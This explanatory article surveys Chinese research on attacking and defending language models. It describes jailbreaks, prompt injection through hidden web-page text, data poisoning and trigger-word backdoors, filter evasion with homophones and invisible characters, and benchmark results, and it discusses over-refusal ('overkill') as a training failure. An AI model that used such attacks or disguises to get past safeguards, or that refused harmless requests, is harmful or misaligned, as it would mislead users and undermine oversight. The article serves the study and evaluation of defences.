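# Chinese academic research on attacking and defending large language models

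## Attack and defence research and the Chinese bodies involved

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment. Companies that offer them to the public train them to refuse certain requests, and a branch of computer security studies how to defeat and strengthen that training. Researchers look for inputs that make a model give forbidden answers or act against the person using it. They propose defences, other researchers break them, and the cycle repeats. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

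Chinese universities, companies and state laboratories publish a great deal of this research, and some of them also help write the country's rules. The drafters of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) include several leading universities, the AI company DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry. The document is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654. Companies are not legally required to follow such standards, but regulators widely use them to judge compliance with binding rules, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

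### How a model learns to refuse

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. At this point the model will continue almost any document, including a recipe for poison. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests paired with good answers, which for dangerous requests are polite refusals. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers adjust the main model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

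Training makes a model likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but it usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so a request that looks different enough may get through. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) trace the main attack strategies to abilities that developers wanted models to have, such as completing a text, following instructions and coping with unfamiliar languages. For example, an attacker can use a model's ability to read ciphers to ask it a forbidden question in cipher.

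Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The survey calls this "overkill" and gives the example of a model that will not explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a computer program. GB/T 45654 covers both insufficient and excessive refusal by requiring providers to make the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

### Attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, developers might train a bookshop's chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot might refuse a customer who asks outright who the murderer is, but reveal the name if the customer asks it to play the butler confessing on the last page. People find some jailbreaks by hand and others by writing software that searches through thousands of phrasings.

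In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read replies. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to comply. The attacker can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can attempt white-box attacks on their models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites an official Chinese warning that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'"

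Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that a model or agent reads while doing a task. For example, a restaurant might put white text on a white web page telling any AI that reads it to recommend the fish. A user who asked an assistant to compare restaurants would then get that recommendation. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents because they can send messages and run commands. In March 2026 China's emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw, an agent that had spread quickly in China, leak data, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

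In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data. If someone plants enough web pages claiming that a certain lake has no bottom, a model trained on them may repeat the claim. A backdoor is a hidden rule, often installed by poisoning. For example, a model might act normally until a prompt contains the word "marigold", and then answer in rhyme. Ordinary testing will miss this unless a tester happens to type "marigold". Such defects can also spread, because developers build new models on top of open ones.

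Data extraction is getting a model to reveal text it memorised in training or private material it is using for a task. For example, if an unpublished poem was in the training data, a model given its first line may supply the rest. The same method could expose a patient's medical record.

Some attacks don't fit these classes. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could send DeepSeek's R1 model into endless reasoning, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. Such an attack wastes computing time without producing forbidden content or stealing anything.

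### Defences

The obvious remedy is more safety training that includes known attacks. If the bookshop's developers add the butler prompt to the training data, paired with a refusal, that prompt stops working, but the parrot prompt can still succeed. GB/T 45654 suggests that providers keep a bank of questions known to draw out risky answers, train against it, and test again after every update.

A guardrail is a separate filter or model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model. In the bookshop example, it would block any reply that contains a murderer's name. Under the Chinese standard, providers must screen users' inputs with keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools, and suspend service to people who keep entering illegal content. Keyword lists are fast and cheap to run, but they miss paraphrases and block harmless sentences.

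Unlearning removes a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. If the assistant no longer knows how the novel ends, role play cannot make it reveal the ending. It is hard to check that the knowledge is gone, since it may only have become harder to retrieve. GB/T 45654 lists unlearning as one way to repair a backdoor. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as official Chinese guidance recommends for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

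Monitoring means watching the system in use. The bookshop's staff might notice one customer asking about forty last pages in an hour. The standard requires continuous monitoring of inputs for injection, data theft and other attacks.

In September 2026, ten months after the requirements in GB/T 45654 took effect, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology centre of China's internet regulator, said that the country still urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of guardrails. China National Radio's website, 央广网, reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

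### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, successes divided by attempts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reply to attempt $i$, and $J$ is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nearly all the difficulty comes from $J$. Lin and colleagues note that some studies count a reply as a success if it lacks set phrases such as "I am sorry", while others have a language model judge the reply. Suppose someone tries ten jailbreaks on the bookshop assistant.

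| Reply | Number | Successes, judged by "I am sorry" | Successes, judged by reading the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry", and a refusal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "I am sorry", then the murderer's name | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A refusal in other words | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The murderer's name | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack success rate** | **10** | **50%** | **30%** |

Both columns use the same model and the same replies. The keyword judge gets four of the ten replies wrong, but its errors run in both directions and partly cancel, so the 20-point gap understates its error rate.

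The denominator can also mislead. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, ten attempts at the same question give a chance of $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, that at least one works. A paper that counts broken questions will therefore report a much higher figure than one that counts attempts. Relative figures are even more misleading because they leave out the starting rate. ChinAI quotes a Chinese test body's finding that one domestic model showed a "200% surge" in harmful output under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. The figure also depends on what the testers count as harmful.

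### What anquan covers

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety, roughly protection against accidents, and security, roughly protection against enemies, so translators into English have to choose. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "safety", but the same committee's English title for GB/T 45654 uses "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, used "safety" in the title instead because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to *China's Plan to Lead in AI* retranslated part of a government plan whose published English version used "security" throughout. The passage covers both national security and the monitoring of AI systems, so neither English word fits all of it. Ding writes "safety/security"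 in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which is clumsy but probably the best policy.

The breadth of the word anquan, which means both safety and security, is political as well as linguistic. The word also covers state security. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) records that the Chinese intelligence ministry has described political security, meaning the survival of the regime, as the foundation of state security. On that view, a chatbot has an anquan problem if it criticises the Communist Party, leaks medical records or helps with a weapon. According to a note in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a draft standard on training data, the standard's idea of safety and security includes physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the party.

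The risks covered vary by document. GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and the rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongs, harm to individuals' rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The list does not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260's non-binding framework has covered both since its first version in 2024. Sheehan and Singer conclude that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with other concerns secondary. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank that did examine loss of control ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the near-term likelihood was small.

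Claims about AI anquan can be misread in translation. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on it, translated as "AI safety and security" in the English version. Singer read the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected that ten of the signatories had contributed to GB/T 45654, a standard that puts political content first. Its researcher also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and gave stock statements about government support for minority cultures. The sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity, so a judge using them could mark those replies correct, whereas one using Lin and colleagues' definitions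 would mark them as overkill.

The objection is right about what the standard tests, but it does not show that the signatories had only content in mind. The second version of TC260's framework, released less than two months later, covers weapons and loss of control more fully. An analyst who reads "this method improves model safety" in a translated abstract should find the list of risks or the test questions before comparing the claim with any other. Even the official phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked institutions.

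### The public bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's chief online censor and main regulator of public generative AI services. It runs the filing procedure, which includes a security assessment, that these services must complete before launch. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against companies that had skipped the filing or committed other offences.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the security requirements for generative AI. It formally belongs to the standards administration, though Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. All four vice-chairs come from technical bodies backed by a ministry or regulator.

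The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose job is to promote the AI industry. CAICT tests the industry's models. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to a benchmark that already covered content and resistance to attack.

The Third Research Institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and deals with AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime. The institute helped draft GB/T 45654.

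CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, issues warnings such as the one about OpenClaw. Jiang (2025) reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* that CNCERT also helped develop the second version of TC260's framework.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, or CNITSEC, tests technology products, analyses their vulnerabilities and runs a national vulnerability database. CNITSEC (2017) describes itself as a facility authorised by the central government. Joske and Jeon report that it was run by a research bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency. That bureau was the ministry's 13th until a reorganisation that began in 2018. The counterespionage bureau is now the 13th, but "13th Bureau" in older references to CNITSEC means the research bureau.

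### Five dates

- **2023:** The government issues interim measures on generative AI services, the first Chinese regulation devoted to them. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must file before launch.
- **29 February 2024:** TC260 publishes a technical document on the security of generative AI services, with more than 30 named risks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) identifies it as the basis for the later national standards.
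- **9 September 2024:** TC260 releases the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The second follows a year later.
- **1 November 2025:** GB/T 45654 takes effect, six months after its issue.
- **14 September 2026:** TC260 releases version 3.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, records. The new version puts more weight on grading risks and matching the countermeasures to the grade.

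## How much research is published

Chinese researchers now publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of the most capable AI models, nearly four times as many as in early 2024. Whether China publishes more than the United States depends on what is counted. American organisations lead in a broad count of safety articles from 2019 to 2024, but Chinese organisations lead by two to one in a count of conference papers from 2025. Neither count includes a separate figure for papers on attacking or defending language models.

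### Concordia AI's monthly count

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, keeps a database of Chinese papers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of 6 papers a month for seven months, then nearly 15 a month for the six months before May 2024, or about 130 papers in total. A new edition came out in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes the new edition's figures of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

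The 2024 edition includes only papers that study a frontier model and to which Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution". A frontier model mostly means a large general-purpose model or one built for scientific research. Preprints, which authors post online before any review, count alongside published papers. Concordia leaves out work on smaller models and concedes that this excludes many relevant papers. It also leaves out work on autonomous weapons and much of AI security, such as protecting a model's weights or data, but includes work on resisting hostile inputs.

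These rules don't match the field of attack and defence. They exclude work on backdoors in small language models but include a study of whether a model's values carry over from one language to another, which involves no attack. The figure of 57 papers a month is therefore not an accurate count of China's research on jailbreaks, backdoors and guardrails, because it includes papers on other topics and misses some relevant ones. The total doesn't show which error is larger.

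The growth sum is simple:

$$\frac{57}{36} \approx 1.58 \qquad \left(\frac{57}{36}\right)^{12/10} \approx 1.74$$

That is 58% in ten months, or roughly 74% a year. I would not lean on it, and neither should a briefing note.

Counts from two months are weak evidence of a trend. If papers appear independently, chance moves a monthly count of 36 up or down by about 6, its square root, and a count of 57 by 7 or 8. The 95% range for annual growth therefore runs from about 5% to about 185%. Researchers also post preprints in bunches around conference deadlines, and April and June fall at different points in the conference calendar.

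The count rose from about 15 papers a month in the half-year centred on the end of January 2024 to 57 in April 2026, which is growth of about 83% a year, with a range of roughly 55% to 115%. The range is narrower than it is with a shorter baseline because the starting figure comes from some 90 papers and the error is spread over 26 months. The estimate assumes that Concordia applied the same rules and searched equally hard in both editions, since better coverage would look just like growth. Comparing the two editions' methods notes before quoting the estimate would help check this assumption.

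### China and the United States

Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so its figures can't show China's share of the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts AI safety articles of all kinds by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six AI conferences.

| Count | China | United States |
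|---|---|---|
| ETO, all safety articles, 2019–2024 | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) |
| ETO, most-cited safety articles, 2019–2024 | 916 (16%) | 1,643 (30%) |
| Stanford HAI, conference papers, 2024 | 322 (25%) | 788 (62%) |
| Stanford HAI, conference papers, 2025 | 812 (53%) | 394 (26%) |

By 2024, the gap between Chinese and American output was narrower than ETO's six-year totals indicate. Chinese output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew 66%. Assuming steady growth in both countries, the United States would have published about 2,500 articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, or 85% of the American figure. Over the whole period, China's output was 57% of America's.

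ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* relies on a machine learning model that ETO trained to identify articles fitting a very broad definition of safety and security, so the articles vary widely. The model sometimes picks wrongly, and ETO calls its figures estimates. Robert Bosch, an engineering company best known for car parts and appliances, is among the ten companies with the most articles, which suggests that much of this work has little to do with chatbots.

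ETO's editions also do not form a reliable time series. *Still a drop in the bucket* attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 to American organisations, or some 13,500. The later table has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The total should have risen, because the later window replaces 2018 with 2024, when American output was two-thirds higher than in 2019. ETO almost certainly changed its classifier, its corpus or its data on affiliations. The drop from 30% to 21% is therefore poor evidence of an American decline. The American share of the most-cited articles fell even more steeply, from 58% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% in the next edition and 30% in the latest table. China's share of all safety articles was 12% each time.

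Stanford HAI's figures need even more care. Between 2024 and 2025, at the same six conferences, the American count halved and the Chinese count rose two and a half times, while the total number of papers grew by only 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publishing. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* confirms that lead, finding China on roughly twice as many indexed AI papers as the United States in 2025.

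But one country's research community rarely overtakes another's in a single year. The think tank Carnegie China studied authors at NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, and found that the share working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34% (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). This large shift took three years and left China ahead by about 1.2 to one. The study covers authors in every branch of AI, so it can't settle the matter. Still, a change in how Stanford HAI assigned papers to countries may explain part of the jump, and a second year of data would help to check this. China was probably ahead at these conferences in 2025, but the margin is uncertain.

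Stanford HAI's national totals also cover fairness, privacy and transparency. Security and safety accounted for 641 of the 1,521 papers in 2025. The six conferences do not include the main computer security meetings, such as USENIX Security and the ACM's CCS, or the main language-processing ones, where researchers present many papers on jailbreaks and backdoors.

### A procedure for a narrower count

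An analyst can count attack and defence papers directly, in six steps.

1. Write down what qualifies. A workable rule is that the paper's main contribution must be an attack on a language model or agent, a defence, or a test of either. Settle the awkward cases in advance, such as surveys, models that also read images, and unlearning for copyright reasons.
2. Search titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and on the preprint server arXiv. Run the Chinese terms separately in CNKI, the main database of Chinese journals. Require one term for the model and one for the attack or defence. "Backdoor" alone brings in statistics papers on causal inference, and "guardrail" alone brings in roads.
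3. Use whole calendar years, and date each paper by its first public appearance. Record the day of the search, because indexes take months to fill.
4. Remove duplicates. Match identifiers first, then titles stripped of punctuation, then author lists, since authors often rename a preprint when a conference accepts it. Keep the earliest date.
5. Record the institution and country of every author as printed on the paper.
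6. Check a sample by hand, and correct the total.

| Subject | English terms | Chinese terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | large language model, LLM, foundation model | 大语言模型, 大模型 |
| Jailbreak | jailbreak, red teaming | 越狱, 红队测试 |
| Prompt injection | prompt injection | 提示注入, 提示词注入 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | data poisoning, backdoor | 数据投毒, 后门 |
| Data extraction | training data extraction | 训练数据提取 |
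| Defence | guardrail, safety alignment, unlearning | 护栏, 安全对齐, 机器遗忘 |

A language model can apply the rule to thousands of abstracts, provided that a person checks its work. The correction in step six uses two rates. Precision, $p$, is the share of sampled hits that really qualify. Recall, $r$, is the share of a separate list of known papers that the search found. With $H$ hits, the estimated number of papers is

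$$N = H \times \frac{p}{r}$$

If a search returns 1,000 papers, 80% of a sample qualify, and the search caught 70% of the known list, the estimate is about 1,140 qualifying papers. The fortnightly bulletin described in Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* covers Chinese technical safety papers and could supply part of the known list. But newsletters tend to cover prominent papers, which are easier to find, so a list drawn only from newsletters will overstate the search's recall and make the estimate too low.

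To estimate a national share, an analyst would need to run the same search and checks on American papers. The analyst could then compare the result with a figure for AI research as a whole, which is easy to get using Poleg's method of filtering OpenAlex by year and subject.

### Where the count goes wrong

Many Chinese researchers work abroad. In the Carnegie China study, 57% of the NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China, while 41% worked there. Counting authors by employer is better than counting by education for measuring what Chinese institutions produce, and surnames are useless for either count. An employer's nationality doesn't always match where the work was done. Concordia lists a ByteDance team among its key Chinese research groups, but leaves it off a chart of their locations because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. It also includes Microsoft's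 research laboratory in Asia. An analyst should record the company's home country and the author's place of work in separate columns.

Papers with authors in more than one country inflate national totals because they are counted once for each country. In Stanford HAI's 2025 figures, the ten leading countries and territories add up to 1,811 papers, although the conferences accepted only 1,521. Hong Kong's 98 papers are listed separately from the mainland's 812, and adding the two figures would count some papers twice. The usual remedy is to divide credit for each paper equally among its authors. Suppose one paper has four authors in China, another has three in China and one in the United States, and a third has one in China and three in the United States. Dividing by author gives China two papers and the United States one, which adds up to the actual number of papers, whereas counting each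 paper once for every country gives China three and the United States two.

Counting preprints may overstate growth in research, because some never pass peer review and AI writing tools have made them easier to produce. Excluding preprints undercounts recent work, because a paper posted in April 2026 has had little time to reach a conference. The analyst can report totals with and without preprints, and check what share of each year's preprints appeared in a reviewed venue within, say, eighteen months.

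ETO's total for China leaves out articles published only in Chinese. ETO's *The state of global AI research* notes that Chinese organisations' counts would probably be higher if these were included. Institutes that mainly serve Chinese ministries or the police have less reason to write in English, so an English-only search probably misses a larger share of their work than of a leading university's. ETO also lacks affiliations for some articles and can't count research that hasn't been made public.

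Chinese safety articles are about as likely as American ones to be among the most cited of their year. American articles in ETO's table have a higher average number of citations, 48.1 against 35.5, but the Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect them. ETO's list of most-cited articles corrects for this by taking the top tenth of each year separately, and it includes about 13.9% of American articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones. The American lead in highly cited work therefore comes mostly from publishing more. Output can also grow quickly with much less influence, as in India, where it rose 1,481% but only 4% of articles made the list. Citations measure attention rather than quality, however, and researchers may cite a weak jailbreak paper many times because its attack is easy to run as a comparison.

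## What the research studies

Recent Chinese papers on the safety of AI models mostly propose defences or test models for weaknesses. The newsletter AI Safety in China selected 26 papers from mid-2025 to spring 2026, of which 12 propose a defence, nine test models, and only one presents an attack. None of the 26 is mainly about political content, although political questions make up between a sixth and a fifth of each of two recent Chinese-language test sets.

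### How a Chinese benchmark is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the replies, which lets researchers compare models. Chinese teams were building their own by 2023. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) summarises a 2023 framework with eight kinds of unsafe situation and six kinds of attack. SafetyBench, another early example, has about 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English.

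Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and need no judge, but they test whether a model can recognise a safe answer, not whether it will give one. The bookshop's chatbot could correctly choose "do not reveal the murderer" in a test and still reveal him to a customer. Later benchmarks therefore use open questions and assess the model's written answers.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, built *JailBench* in the usual order, starting with a list of risks. They worked with security and language experts to divide a 2024 version of TC260's security requirements into five areas and 40 types of risk. One of the areas is violations of socialist core values.

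Next the team collected harmful questions from public datasets, translated them into Chinese and corrected them by hand. ChatGPT sorted the unlabelled questions and wrote more for the risks that had too few, and people checked a sample of the labels. This produced over 10,000 questions. Well-trained models refuse most such questions when asked directly, so the team paired each of 540 questions with 20 jailbreak prompts, making 10,800 test cases. A judge then decides whether each reply is harmful.

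The team tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The average attack success rate was 3.2% for the plain questions and 59.0% with jailbreaks. Under attack, GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 34.5%, and the French model Mistral-7B had the highest, at 78.1%. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese models did better than foreign ones on the plain questions, particularly on socialist core values, and suggest that Chinese developers had managed safety more strictly in training. This advantage disappears under attack when their results are averaged by country.

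| Average attack success rate | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| All risks, 5 Chinese models | 0.9% | 61.3% |
| All risks, 8 foreign models | 4.6% | 57.5% |
| Socialist core values, 5 Chinese models | 1.2% | 58.4% |
| Socialist core values, 8 foreign models | 8.7% | 54.6% |

GPT-4 accounts for most of the foreign models' lead in the right-hand column. Without it, the Chinese and foreign models are within a point of each other, both overall and on socialist core values. Chinese developers had apparently taught their models to refuse political questions asked directly, as a regulator would most likely ask them, without making the models any harder to jailbreak.

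The 59% figure reflects how models cope with strong attacks, because Liu and colleagues generated over 1,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the 20 they rated most effective. An ordinary user would succeed much less often. The 10,800 cases reuse the same 540 questions 20 times each, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The results for plain questions appear to come from those same 540, in which case GPT-4's rate of 0.2% represents a single bad reply.

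The paper also ranks Chinese benchmarks by how often ChatGPT fails them. JailBench ranks first at 73.9%, ahead of Flames (from the Shanghai AI Laboratory) at 53.1% and SafetyBench at 19.6%. But a higher failure rate doesn't make a better benchmark, because adding strong jailbreaks can raise the rate for any question set. SafetyBench's figure also presumably counts wrong multiple-choice answers rather than successful attacks. The paper also finds that larger models in a family are generally easier to jailbreak, but this finding rests largely on two pairs of models.

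### Why Chinese needs its own tests

An English benchmark translated into Chinese doesn't cover disguises that depend on the Chinese writing system. Many Chinese characters sound alike, so writers can replace a word with one that sounds similar. For example, 和谐 (héxié, "harmony") sounds almost the same as 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab"). Officials had justified censorship in the name of harmony, and Chinese internet users began writing "river crab" to mean censorship. A keyword filter that looks for 和谐 would miss 河蟹.

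*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such disguises. It covers four classes: words in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese in Latin letters; characters that sound or look like the intended ones; text mixed with digits, symbols or emoji; and invisible characters. JailBench includes none of these. CSSBench has about 150 questions in each of six subject areas, in multiple-choice, true-or-false and open form, and a language model judges the replies.

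The team tested ten Chinese models small enough to run cheaply or on a user's own device. Overall attack success ranged from 30.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 47.4% for MiniCPM4-0.5B. Success varied more by topic than by model. Between 53% and 77% of attacks succeeded for adult content, 32% to 43% for public and political safety, and 5% to 14% for privacy. Measuring how much the disguises contribute would require comparing each rate with the rate for the same questions in plain Chinese.

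The ranking of the models depends on how the overall rate is calculated. The six areas are almost equal in size, so a model's overall rate should be close to the average of its six rates, but for several models it is about ten points higher. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B ranks fifth by overall rate, with 41.1%, but first by a simple average of the six areas, with 31.1%. The overall rate probably gives extra weight to one of the question formats. Until the weighting is clear, the results for each area are safer to quote.

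Chinese also needs its own tests for excessive refusal. English tests include harmless questions with violent wording, such as how to kill a child process on a computer. Translated into Chinese, this can read as an ordinary technical phrase that no longer triggers a refusal. Borderline questions in real Chinese usage more often involve indirect political discussion and euphemisms used to avoid censorship. The team used Google's Gemini 3 to rewrite translated questions and write new ones, then filtered them by hand, keeping 250 harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse.

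Zhou and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in one composite error rate. In simplified form it is

$$\text{CER} = \frac{N_M A + N_B R}{N_M + N_B}$$

where $N_M$ is the number of harmful questions, $A$ the attack success rate, $N_B$ the number of borderline questions and $R$ the share of those that the model refuses. With about 900 harmful questions and 250 borderline ones, a model that refused everything would score 250/1,150, or 22%. Qwen3-8B would score about 24% even if it never refused a harmless question. A program that replied "no" to everything would therefore beat all ten models. The composite rate can help compare models that behave fairly similarly, but the two underlying rates are more useful to anyone deciding which model to deploy.

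Three of the paper's six authors, including the first, work in Singapore. Although the benchmark is very Chinese in character, only half of it counts as Chinese when credit is divided among authors.

### Attacks, defences and judges in one framework

Researchers who propose a new jailbreak often test it against a few defences, using a judge they chose themselves. Two papers can report very different success rates simply because their defences or judges differ. Combined frameworks put many methods into one piece of software so that researchers can change one part at a time.

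*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 attack methods, 29 defences and 19 ways of judging replies. The lead institution is TeleAI, the AI institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom. The team added one attack and one judge of its own, and tested 14 models with 342 harmful requests in 12 risk categories. PandaGuard, an older framework, covers 49 models and also has 19 attacks, but only 12 defences.

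Of the 29 defences, nine screen or change the input, three check or correct the output, and 12 change how the model produces its reply without altering its weights, for example by adding a safety reminder to its instructions. The other five retrain or edit the model itself, which a company cannot do if it only rents access to someone else's model.

These numbers count the available tools, and a team may not have tried every combination of them. Pairing 19 attacks with 29 defences gives 551 combinations. Running them all on 14 models with 342 requests would take about 2.6 million replies, before any scoring by the 19 judges. Many combinations are also impossible, since nine of the models are closed and some methods need access to a model's weights.

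The framework counts an attack as successful only if the reply both breaks the safety policy and answers the request, which is a stricter test than checking for harmfulness alone. If an assistant is asked for the murderer's name and replies with insults, the attack has failed, even though the reply breaks the policy.

Chen and colleagues measure usefulness as well as safety, because a defence can stop every attack by making the model refuse everything. The trade-off is between protection and loss of usefulness. Suppose jailbreaks work on the bookshop assistant 40% of the time and it answers 95 out of 100 ordinary questions. One filter cuts the jailbreak success rate to 10%, and the assistant still answers 90 questions. Another cuts the rate to 5%, but the assistant answers only 60. Most bookshops would choose the first filter, even though the second stops more attacks.

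Researchers use "usefulness" for both the quality of a model's answers and its willingness to answer harmless questions. A defence can damage one without affecting the other, so trade-offs from different papers are comparable only if the papers measure usefulness in the same way. Small samples also limit comparisons. If a test set has 342 requests in 12 categories, a typical category has about 28, and the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points for that category, compared with about five for the whole set.

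### The move to frontier risk

By early 2024, Chinese benchmarks had begun to cover more than offensive or illegal content. *The State of AI Safety in China* reported that earlier evaluations had concentrated on toxicity, bias and content security, but that attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse was growing. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench included over 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malicious software and attacks on infrastructure.

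*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a much wider scope. It lists 94 risks in 20 groups, including hate speech, self-replication, and risks involving robots and scientific research. The team, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested 22 Chinese and foreign models that were current in early 2026 or slightly older, and used five jailbreak methods on some of the questions.

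Without an attack, requests for ordinary harmful content succeeded less than 5% of the time on 17 of the 18 models in this part of the test. With jailbreaks, the rate was still below 5% for 11 models, but it reached 33% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that its developer optimised for long reasoning. The standard version reached only 10%. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that pushing for better reasoning can make models less safe. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since DeepSeek may have put less safety training into the specialised version.

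The results were stranger for the scientific questions, which cover seven subjects, including biology, chemistry and pharmacy. Under direct prompting, 11 of the 13 models had average success rates between 23% and 26%, and the other two were slightly higher. With jailbreaks added, the models' rates ranged from 1.6% to 55.3%.

| Model | Direct prompting | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8% | 1.6% |
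| Kimi K2.5 | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 29.2% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 23.9% | 55.3% |

Nine of the 13 models were safer when attacked than when not attacked. One possible reason is that the wording of a jailbreak alerts a well-trained model to a request that it would otherwise treat as ordinary science. Tong and colleagues suggest that standard scientific questions can work as accidental jailbreaks.

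The judge may also have marked legitimate answers as harmful. The 13 models come from seven developers with very different safety training, yet their direct scores are within six points of each other, and every model "failed" more than half the pharmacy questions. This agreement suggests that the scores partly reflect the questions or the judge. The direct rate of about 25% is therefore weak evidence that a quarter of dangerous scientific requests get through. The rates under attack differ more between models.

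The score increments in some subjects are consistent with very small question sets, about 41 questions in pharmacy and 34 in geography. One more bad reply in geography changes a model's score under direct prompting by three points. The pharmacy questions also raise every model's average under direct prompting by about four to seven points.

Tong and colleagues conclude that models with published weights are more vulnerable to malicious scientific requests than closed ones. The two groups averaged about 30% and 17% under attack, respectively. But Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, did better than most of the closed models, and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the worst overall.

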